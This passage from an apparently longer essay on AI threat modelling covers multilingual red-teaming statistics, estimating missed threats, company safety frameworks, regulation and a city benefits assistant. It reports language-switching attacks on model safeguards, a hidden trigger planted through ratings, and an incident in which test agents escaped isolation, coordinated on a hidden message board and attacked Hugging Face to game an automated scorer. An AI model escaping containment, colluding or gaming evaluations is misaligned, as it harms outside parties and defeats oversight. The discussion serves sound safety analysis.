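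Gaikwad left the copyright requests out of the results because they measured ability rather than safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. For the other 75 requests, the numbers of unsafe answers were:

| Language | Standard (of 50) | Contextual (of 25) | Total (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
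| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The five other languages together produced 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts, or 9.3%. Gaikwad used Fisher's exact test to ask how likely this pattern would be if language made no difference. If the 35 unsafe answers had fallen at random among all 450 prompts, the chance that none would fall among the 75 English ones is

C(375, 35) / C(450, 35) ≈ 0.0013

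where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The test can't rule out errors in measurement, however. Nobody checked the classifier's labels against those of native speakers or a stronger classifier. A classifier that wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless answers in the other languages and none in English would have produced much the same table even if the model were equally safe in all six. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a judge from the same Llama Guard family unreliable on difficult answers, so such errors are a serious possibility. Gaikwad did partly check the translations by keeping only prompts on which two translation programs roughly agreed. This changed no language's rate by more than 2.4 percentage points.

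The samples are also small. The 24% rate for contextual requests in Yoruba is based on six answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 11.5% to 43.4%. The 375 prompts are 75 requests in five languages, but the test treats them as independent. If the same seven requests failed in every language, that would be much weaker evidence than 35 separate failures.

Gaikwad presents the experiment as proof that the problem exists rather than as a measure of its size. He regards the figures as a lower bound because machine translation loses slang, religious references and local euphemisms. But false alarms by the classifier would raise the figures, so they may not be a lower bound. The experiment is best read as a good reason to test in other languages. The invented city's two languages need separate tests, with speakers of each language checking the verdicts.

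### Does automation lengthen the list?

Gaikwad's experiment supports a broader argument about the coverage gap, meaning the harms and settings that people encounter in deployment but the threat model omits. Several studies have found that automated red-teaming discovers more weaknesses than human red-teaming, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts these findings but disagrees with readers who conclude that human testers are becoming unnecessary. The studies measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a list of harms that developers fixed in advance. An automated attacker can try thousands of wordings for each harm on the list, but more attempts won't reveal harms that the list omits. People usually need to know the place or group where a harm occurs to notice that it is missing, so Gaikwad wants testers whose circumstances differ from the developers'.

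The experiment bears on only part of this argument. It used HarmBench's existing harms and changed the language, so it tested for missing conditions, not missing harms. Gaikwad came up with the idea of adding languages, and automated tools did the remaining work.

Gaikwad's main precedent for experts drawing up a list badly but searching it well comes from banking. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson studied how criminals had actually defrauded cash machines. He was advising hundreds of customers who were suing British banks over withdrawals they said they hadn't made. He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, analyzed victims' statements and searched the literature.

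Anderson concluded that the threat model behind the banks' security equipment was "completely wrong." The designers had prepared for criminals with the skills of a government intelligence agency, and had assumed that banks would know how to use the equipment. Most of the real frauds exploited careless procedures and simple programming mistakes, which took no such skills. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that handed out cards and PINs through its branches might expect employees to steal them about twice every working day. Of the technical attacks that most worried the industry, only two had caused losses, and both could equally count as mistakes in using the equipment.

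Gaikwad blames the evaluators' mathematical training, which directed their attention to mathematical attacks. Anderson himself puts more weight on a lack of feedback. When an aircraft crashes, investigators publish what went wrong and other engineers learn from it. But when customers complained to British banks, the banks told them that they were mistaken or lying, or that friends or relatives had robbed them. There were no central records of complaints, so nobody could see a pattern. Stolen cards were often used near the victim's home, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless, although a thief at the local branch would also have used them there.

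Anderson's explanation partly supports the main reply to Gaikwad, which is that developers can close the gap after release by collecting reports of harm and fixing what they find. Gaikwad agrees that this helps and notes that researchers in 2023 got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by using other languages, far more often than in the new experiment. This comparison is weak evidence of progress because the two experiments used different models and different tests.

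Gaikwad answers that developers can fix only the problems they hear about. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they contain few harms to people that news rarely covers. Fixing reported problems faster would not reveal the unreported ones. This seems right, though it supports better ways to report harm as much as it supports different testers. Reports also come too late for some losses, such as a leaked address.

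Gaikwad names three results that would count against the thesis:

- An automated attacker that works only from an English-centered list finds harms specific to other cultures as often as testers from those cultures do.
- The harms that English tests miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and countries.
- Systems for reporting incidents pick up harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English, with no bias toward people who have easier access.

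The six-language experiment is a first test of whether the missed harms are spread randomly. It leaves the other two possibilities open.

### Can current models propose missing harms?

A language model doesn't have to work from a fixed list, so the argument about fixed lists doesn't show that AI can't extend one. The best evidence so far comes from *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026). Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues used a Gemini model to pick out 575,000 posts about harm from AI among 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model summarized each post, extracted topics from the summaries and merged them into categories, without starting from an existing list of harms.

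The result has 12 categories with 47 subdivisions. According to Rowe and colleagues, it covers the risks on established expert lists and adds more specific harms missing from those lists, such as distinct kinds of privacy violation. In the posts, people also described their grief when a company discontinued their AI companion, a harm that a security engineer might not have thought to list.

A current model can find missing entries when it has first-hand accounts to work from. It can't find what nobody posts, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. In a check of 100 posts, about 30% of those the model had kept were not about harm from AI. Gaikwad's thesis still holds in a narrower form, because the new entries came from people outside the development team, even though the model collected and sorted them.

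There is less evidence about models that work only from a description of a system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) studies tools in which language models carry out STPA, the hazard analysis that starts from losses. It warns that such an analysis can miss failures specific to one field, and practicing safety engineers have not yet scored the results. Having another model check the list may not help much. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a tool that generates possible attacks. It used language models to rate the tool's output and acknowledges that the raters can share the generator's blind spots.

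The invented city should ask a model what is missing from its list of threats, since this takes almost no effort. It should also ask people who know what applying for benefits is like. *DisaBench* (2026), a participatory project on harms to disabled people, covers advice that discourages someone from asserting her rights and answers that get worse once she mentions a disability. Neither is on the city's list, and either could cost a household money it is owed.

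### What 300 chats without a failure show

A team can't list the threats it has missed, but it can sometimes estimate how much it has missed. Suppose the invented city draws 300 chats at random from a trial of the assistant, and a benefits adviser reads them all and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the chats are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The city wants the highest rate that the result doesn't make implausible, and by convention "implausible" means a probability below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

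p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The city can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For any sample without failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. The full calculation gives a limit of about 4% for Gaikwad's 75 safe English answers.

With 200,000 conversations a year, an upper limit of 1% still allows up to 2,000 failures. If the city wants to show that no more than 2 forms in 1,000 are wrong, its adviser has to check about 1,500 forms and find no errors.

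The calculation also assumes that the adviser notices every failure. If she notices only half of them, the upper limit doubles to about 2%. An automated judge that overlooks omissions would make the limit higher still, and the city can't correct for this until it measures how many failures the judge misses.

An average can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose only six of the 300 chats came from households where a child stays for part of the week. Six chats without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% for those households. The city could sample extra chats from these households, which would take less work than enlarging the whole sample.

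The city drew its chats from ordinary use, so the 1% limit also doesn't cover attackers, who can trigger a rare failure deliberately.

### Estimating missed threats from two teams

The number of threats still missing from a list is harder to estimate. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a third of a later catch has marks, they conclude that the first catch was about a third of all the fish.

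Suppose two teams examine the housing-benefit assistant separately, in more detail than the city did for its list of twelve threats. Team A finds 24 threats, team B finds 18, and 12 of these are the same. Team A has thus found 12 of team B's 18 threats, or two-thirds. If it has also found two-thirds of all the threats, the total is

24 × 18 / 12 = 36

Together the teams have found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 different threats, so they have missed about six.

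That figure is rough even if the method's assumptions hold. If the teams had shared 10 threats instead of 12, the estimated total would have been 43, with 11 missing. The teams also have to agree when two descriptions refer to the same threat. "He reads her lease" and "someone opens a stored document" might count as one threat or two.

A real penetration test, in which security professionals try to break into a system, gives an idea of how the method performs. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people had eight hours each to attack identical copies of a network. Half could use an AI coding agent, and half could use no language model. One group produced 104 distinct findings and the other 62, with 46 in common. The formula estimates a total of about 140, which is 20 more than the 120 the two groups found together. The full catalog, which also includes what the AI agent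 found on its own, has 128 entries, so at least eight of the estimated 20 missing findings existed.

The most important assumption is that a threat one team finds is no easier than average for the other to find. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose the assistant actually faces 50 threats. Both teams consist of software engineers, who could in principle notice 36 of them. Only someone who has lived on benefits or worked in a housing office could notice the other 14. Team A finds two-thirds of the 36, which is 24, and team B finds half, which is 18. If they search independently, they can expect to have 36 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 12 threats in common.

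These are the same numbers as before, so the formula again gives a total of 36 and six missing threats, but the teams have actually missed 20. They could not detect the mistake from their lists, because the formula has correctly estimated how many threats software engineers could find.

Shared tools can have the same effect as shared training. Yu and colleagues observed that people who used the same AI model tended to follow similar lines of attack. If both of the city's teams ask the same model for ideas, they will find more of the same threats, and the city will conclude that it has missed fewer.

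The city could instead pair the engineers with a team of tenants and benefits advisers. The two teams would find more threats between them, but the formula would then tend to overestimate the total rather than underestimate it. If the teams found 24 and 18 threats with only four in common, the formula would estimate 108 threats in total, mainly because the teams had looked in different places.

Both estimates also depend on how the city collected its evidence. All 300 chats came from people who typed their questions on the website, and both teams examined that version of the assistant. If the city opens a telephone line so that blind residents can speak to the assistant, it can't assume that the failure rate there is below 1% or that only about six threats are missing. A caller's former partner may be in the room and hear every answer, and the city couldn't learn how often that happens by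 sampling more typed chats.

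## Publishing, judging and revising a threat model

Most people who depend on a threat model had no part in writing it. A tenants' group that reads the invented city's page can't repeat the contractor's tests, and it wasn't present when the council chose which losses the threat model would cover. But it can question the city and learn a good deal from a vague answer.

### Questions for someone else's threat model

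Each of these questions has a typical poor answer. The answers here are invented:

| Question | Poor answer | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| What event would prove a guarantee false? | "We use industry-leading safeguards." | No event would contradict it |
| Who could suffer a loss, and did anyone ask them? | "We guard against misuse." | It names neither a loss nor a person |
| How would each threat lead to a loss? | "We monitor cyber and biological risks." | These are headings, with no steps that a safeguard could interrupt |
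| What has to be true for the guarantee to hold, and who would notice if it weren't? | "The model runs in a secure environment." | It leaves out what makes the environment secure and who watches it |
| What does the developer not guarantee, and who deals with it? | "No system is perfect." | This is true of every system, so it rules nothing out |
| Who has tried to prove the document wrong, and could they publish the result? | "Leading experts reviewed our approach." | The experts may have seen only a summary |
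| Who decides what to do when the system exceeds a limit? | "Leadership may consider a pause." | Doing nothing would be consistent with it |
| What would make the authors revise the document? | "We review it regularly." | It names no event and no date |

The tenants' group can also propose its own threat, such as a nephew who fills in his aunt's form and enters his own bank account, and ask two city officials separately whether this would break a guarantee. If the officials disagree, the wording needs more work.

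Omissions are harder to spot than vague wording. GovAI's policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests comparing a company's account of how its model should behave with its advertisements, its safety framework and the tests it ran. The same comparison works for threat models. If a company advertises a model to hospitals but its threat model lists no medical failures, it has probably left something out.

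A threat model can do well on all eight questions and still be wrong, but good answers make it possible for somebody to discover that it is wrong.

### Twelve company frameworks

Around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks that explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve that had been published. Six other companies had made the promise but had not published a framework.

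The SaferAI team took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". One or two researchers proposed the scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so that readers can dispute them.

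| Area | Median | Highest company | Best wording on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column is the most useful. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria describe an ideal borrowed from much older industries. But a company that just copied its competitors' best wording would score three times the median.

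The ranking of companies deserves less trust. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put them almost level. The scores also measure only what companies wrote. A framework gets credit for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high, and a company may not follow its framework. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

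Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios. Meta starts with an outcome, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, then describes how it could happen and which abilities a model would need. Most companies list two to four areas of risk. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for finding risks nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company estimated how likely or how severe its scenarios were.

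The companies also committed to little outside validation. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check of whether their safeguards against misuse work, and both left it optional. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. G42 committed to annual external audits. Anthropic committed to roughly annual ones but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could pass an audit by writing every required report, even if a safeguard didn't work.

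Ten companies scored 10% or less on stating the assumptions behind their protections against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it acknowledged that such protections rest on assumptions, though it did not list them. Some commitments also depended on what competitors did. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic did state this condition, but a customer cannot monitor whether it has been met.

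Google DeepMind and Cohere show the difference between a good and a weak statement of limits. Google DeepMind's framework sets some capability levels for misaligned models but states that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria." Stelling and colleagues reasonably count this against the company, since they were looking for a criterion, but in a threat model the statement would be useful because it tells readers exactly what is missing. Cohere excludes the risk of models that act autonomously or copy themselves, arguing that studies of it are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Weak studies are a reason to call this threat unexamined, but they don't justify excluding it.

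### What the rules require

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, so it would not apply to the invented city, though it might apply to the developer of the city's language model.

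A company that signs has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each one, it develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. The drafters call this "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. The company then explains in a report to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, the company's assumptions about how people will use the model, and the limitations of its safeguards.

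The company must also name the attackers its security should withstand. The code defines one such group in unusually concrete terms, as outsiders with roughly the skill of ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, have major attack infrastructure, and start without access to the company. Readers can tell who is included, even if they may think this attacker is too weak.

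According to CSET, the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, offers a template in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the code and written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. The full reports go to the AI Office, while the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

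American state laws put more weight on publication. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

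A company can be required to publish a framework without being required to state what it does not guarantee. It could describe its committees and tests at length and never mention an attack it can't stop. Fines for breaking its own promises may encourage vagueness, since "we may consider a pause" is very hard to violate. Vague promises also make it hard for an auditor to check the company's conduct against its framework. The EU code reduces this difficulty by requiring measurable risk levels for the four named risks. Its rule about when a justification stops holding comes closest to a duty to state limits, though the people who most need to know those limits may never see them.

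### How much to publish

Hiding how a system works makes an attack harder at first, as Hall and colleagues concede, but relying on it is dangerous because any flaw exists whether or not outsiders know about it. When designers state their assumptions openly, researchers can test them and look for more reliable alternatives. For example, passwords proved fallible in practice, which led to biometric checks and second login steps.

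Publishing a threat model helps only if someone studies it. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who points out that open code is safer only when people study it and developers fix what they find. A page about one city's housing benefit may attract no researchers, and most residents won't study it either. A tenants' association or an independent auditor can do so for them, though the city would probably have to pay for this.

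The risk that people will game a published metric is harder to deal with. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security. The code Alice attaches to her message is just as effective when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret.

The risk of gaming justifies less secrecy than it seems to, because the party with the strongest reason to game a metric is usually the developer, who already knows it. If the public were not told that the invented contractor tunes its assistant on thumbs-up ratings, the contractor could still chase ratings, but the tenants' group could not object.

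Threat details can also help attackers. Security researchers have argued for decades about a similar risk with encrypted messaging and other privacy tools that criminals also use. They have overwhelmingly favored continued research, because the same tools protect journalists and dissidents. Hall and colleagues consider the parallel with AI limited, and some fears about AI, such as human extinction, have no counterpart in that debate. For individual flaws, security researchers developed a compromise in which the finder tells the developer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. The EU code has a similar rule for outside evaluators who test a model on the market. The company may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions.

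The invented city has to decide entry by entry how much to publish. It discloses on its page that anyone with a resident's password can open her lease. A violent former partner might read that, but he would find out anyway by logging in, and the resident needs to know that staff can lock the lease. The entry about planting a hidden trigger through the ratings, however, points fraudsters to a possible attack that nobody has examined, and residents can do nothing with it. The city could shorten that entry to "some attacks through the ratings", give the details to an outside tester, and set a date for publishing the result.

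### When to revise

A threat model can become false without anyone editing it. Four kinds of change should make its authors reread it:

- A new use. If hospital social workers start applying for patients, the city's condition that adults apply for themselves no longer describes the people who use the assistant.
- A new tool. If the assistant can send emails, a hidden instruction in a lease can do more damage.
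- A new model. Tests of the old one are weak evidence about its replacement, even if the replacement scores higher on everything.
- An incident, including a near miss or an incident at another organization with a similar system.

The EU code has much the same list. A company must also update its report when one of the conditions it named in advance is met, or when new findings undermine its tests. Companies with the most capable models generally have to update their reports every six months, even if nothing dramatic has happened. A fixed schedule helps catch gradual changes, such as caseworkers checking the assistant's forms a little less carefully each month.

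Revision can also weaken a document. Stelling and colleagues note that an earlier Google DeepMind framework described one danger level as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the figure. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Neither company clearly explained these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or wanted looser commitments. Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, but it published its reasons at length. The code requires a log of how and why each version differs from the last, which gives critics stated reasons to dispute.

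### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how good the models were at cyberattacks, so OpenAI had left off safeguards that it uses in its public products. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that such tests run in a "highly isolated environment". With those safeguards off, everyone outside the test depended mostly on that isolation for their safety.

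Stated as a threat model, the guarantee would have been that the agents could not harm outsiders as long as they could not reach the internet or one another. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI had enabled neither kind of access, but that the agents gained both. The people who suffered the loss had no say in the test and no reason to know it was happening.

Nobody noticed in time that the condition had failed. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible.

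The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning after earlier tests in which models escaped their environments and attempted real damage. If that is right, the isolation assumption needed revising before the July test began. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

The scale of the attack was also unexpected. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators admits having assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated on an improvised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Analysts who considered one agent at a time would have missed this threat even if they had questioned the isolation.

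The incident also shows that the secrecy of a metric is one more assumption that a capable system under test may attack. According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* suggests that stealing test answers may be the ultimate case of Goodhart's law, but the investigators said the agents could already produce the answers.

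OpenAI responded with tighter limits on internet access, more isolated test environments and closer monitoring of the agents' reasoning. These steps are sensible, but they still rely on the assumption that the agents can be contained, which can fail again. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. A revised threat model should list escape as a threat the company is not fully protected against. It should also state how soon the company would notice an escape, who can stop the test, and whom the company would warn.

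Other developers have reason to revise their threat models too. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described similar escapes. It also reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the work. The July investigation was a good start, but OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only July 7 to 13. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report left out the instructions it had given the agents. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much those instructions contributed.

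### A telephone line for the housing-benefit assistant

The invented city now opens its telephone line for blind residents. Software turns the caller's speech into text, the same assistant answers, and the software reads the reply aloud. Under the city's own rules, a change to the surrounding software suspends every guarantee, including those for people who use the website. The contractor avoids this by building the line as a separate program, and the city publishes a second column:

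| Subject | Website | Telephone line |
|---|---|---|
| Whose file a conversation can open | Only the file of the logged-in resident | Only the file whose number and code the caller entered; the contractor has repeated the proof |
| Stored addresses | Replies never contain the street, house number or postcode | The same, whoever is speaking |
| Amount for one tenant with one lease and one salary | Matches the rulebook | Not guaranteed: nobody has examined how often the software mishears a figure |
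| What the resident confirmed | A dated copy | A dated recording |
| Who else may learn what she says | Anyone who can see her screen | Anyone who can hear the call; she can apply in person instead |

Some of the old wording had to be replaced after the change. The address guarantee applied "whoever is typing", but telephone callers don't type. The guarantee about amounts depended on the resident's answers being correct. If she says that her rent is 615 and the software records 650, her answer was correct but the form is wrong, and the old text would not have settled the case.

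The address guarantee also creates a problem. A sighted resident can notice an old address by reading the form, but a blind resident would need to hear it, which the guarantee forbids. The contractor suggests that the blind resident say her address and the assistant reply only "yes" or "no". But a former partner who had her code could then guess streets until the assistant said yes. The city decides that a caseworker will call the number in the resident's file and confirm the address only after asking whether she can talk freely.

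Blind residents now have a weaker promise than everyone else about the amount on their form. Publishing this difference doesn't make it fair, so the council orders caseworkers to check every telephone form against the recording until an independent adviser has examined 300 of the forms. At 80 forms a month, that will take almost four months.

Those 80 forms also affect the promise of a decision within four weeks. Suppose the city has cleared its backlog, caseworkers can decide 1,150 applications a month, and 1,100 arrive through the website. The telephone line brings the total to 1,180, so the backlog grows by 30 a month. It would take almost three years to reach four weeks of work, about 1,060 applications. But the condition that caseworkers keep up with new applications fails in the first month, so the head of the housing office has to act then, before anyone is waiting too long.
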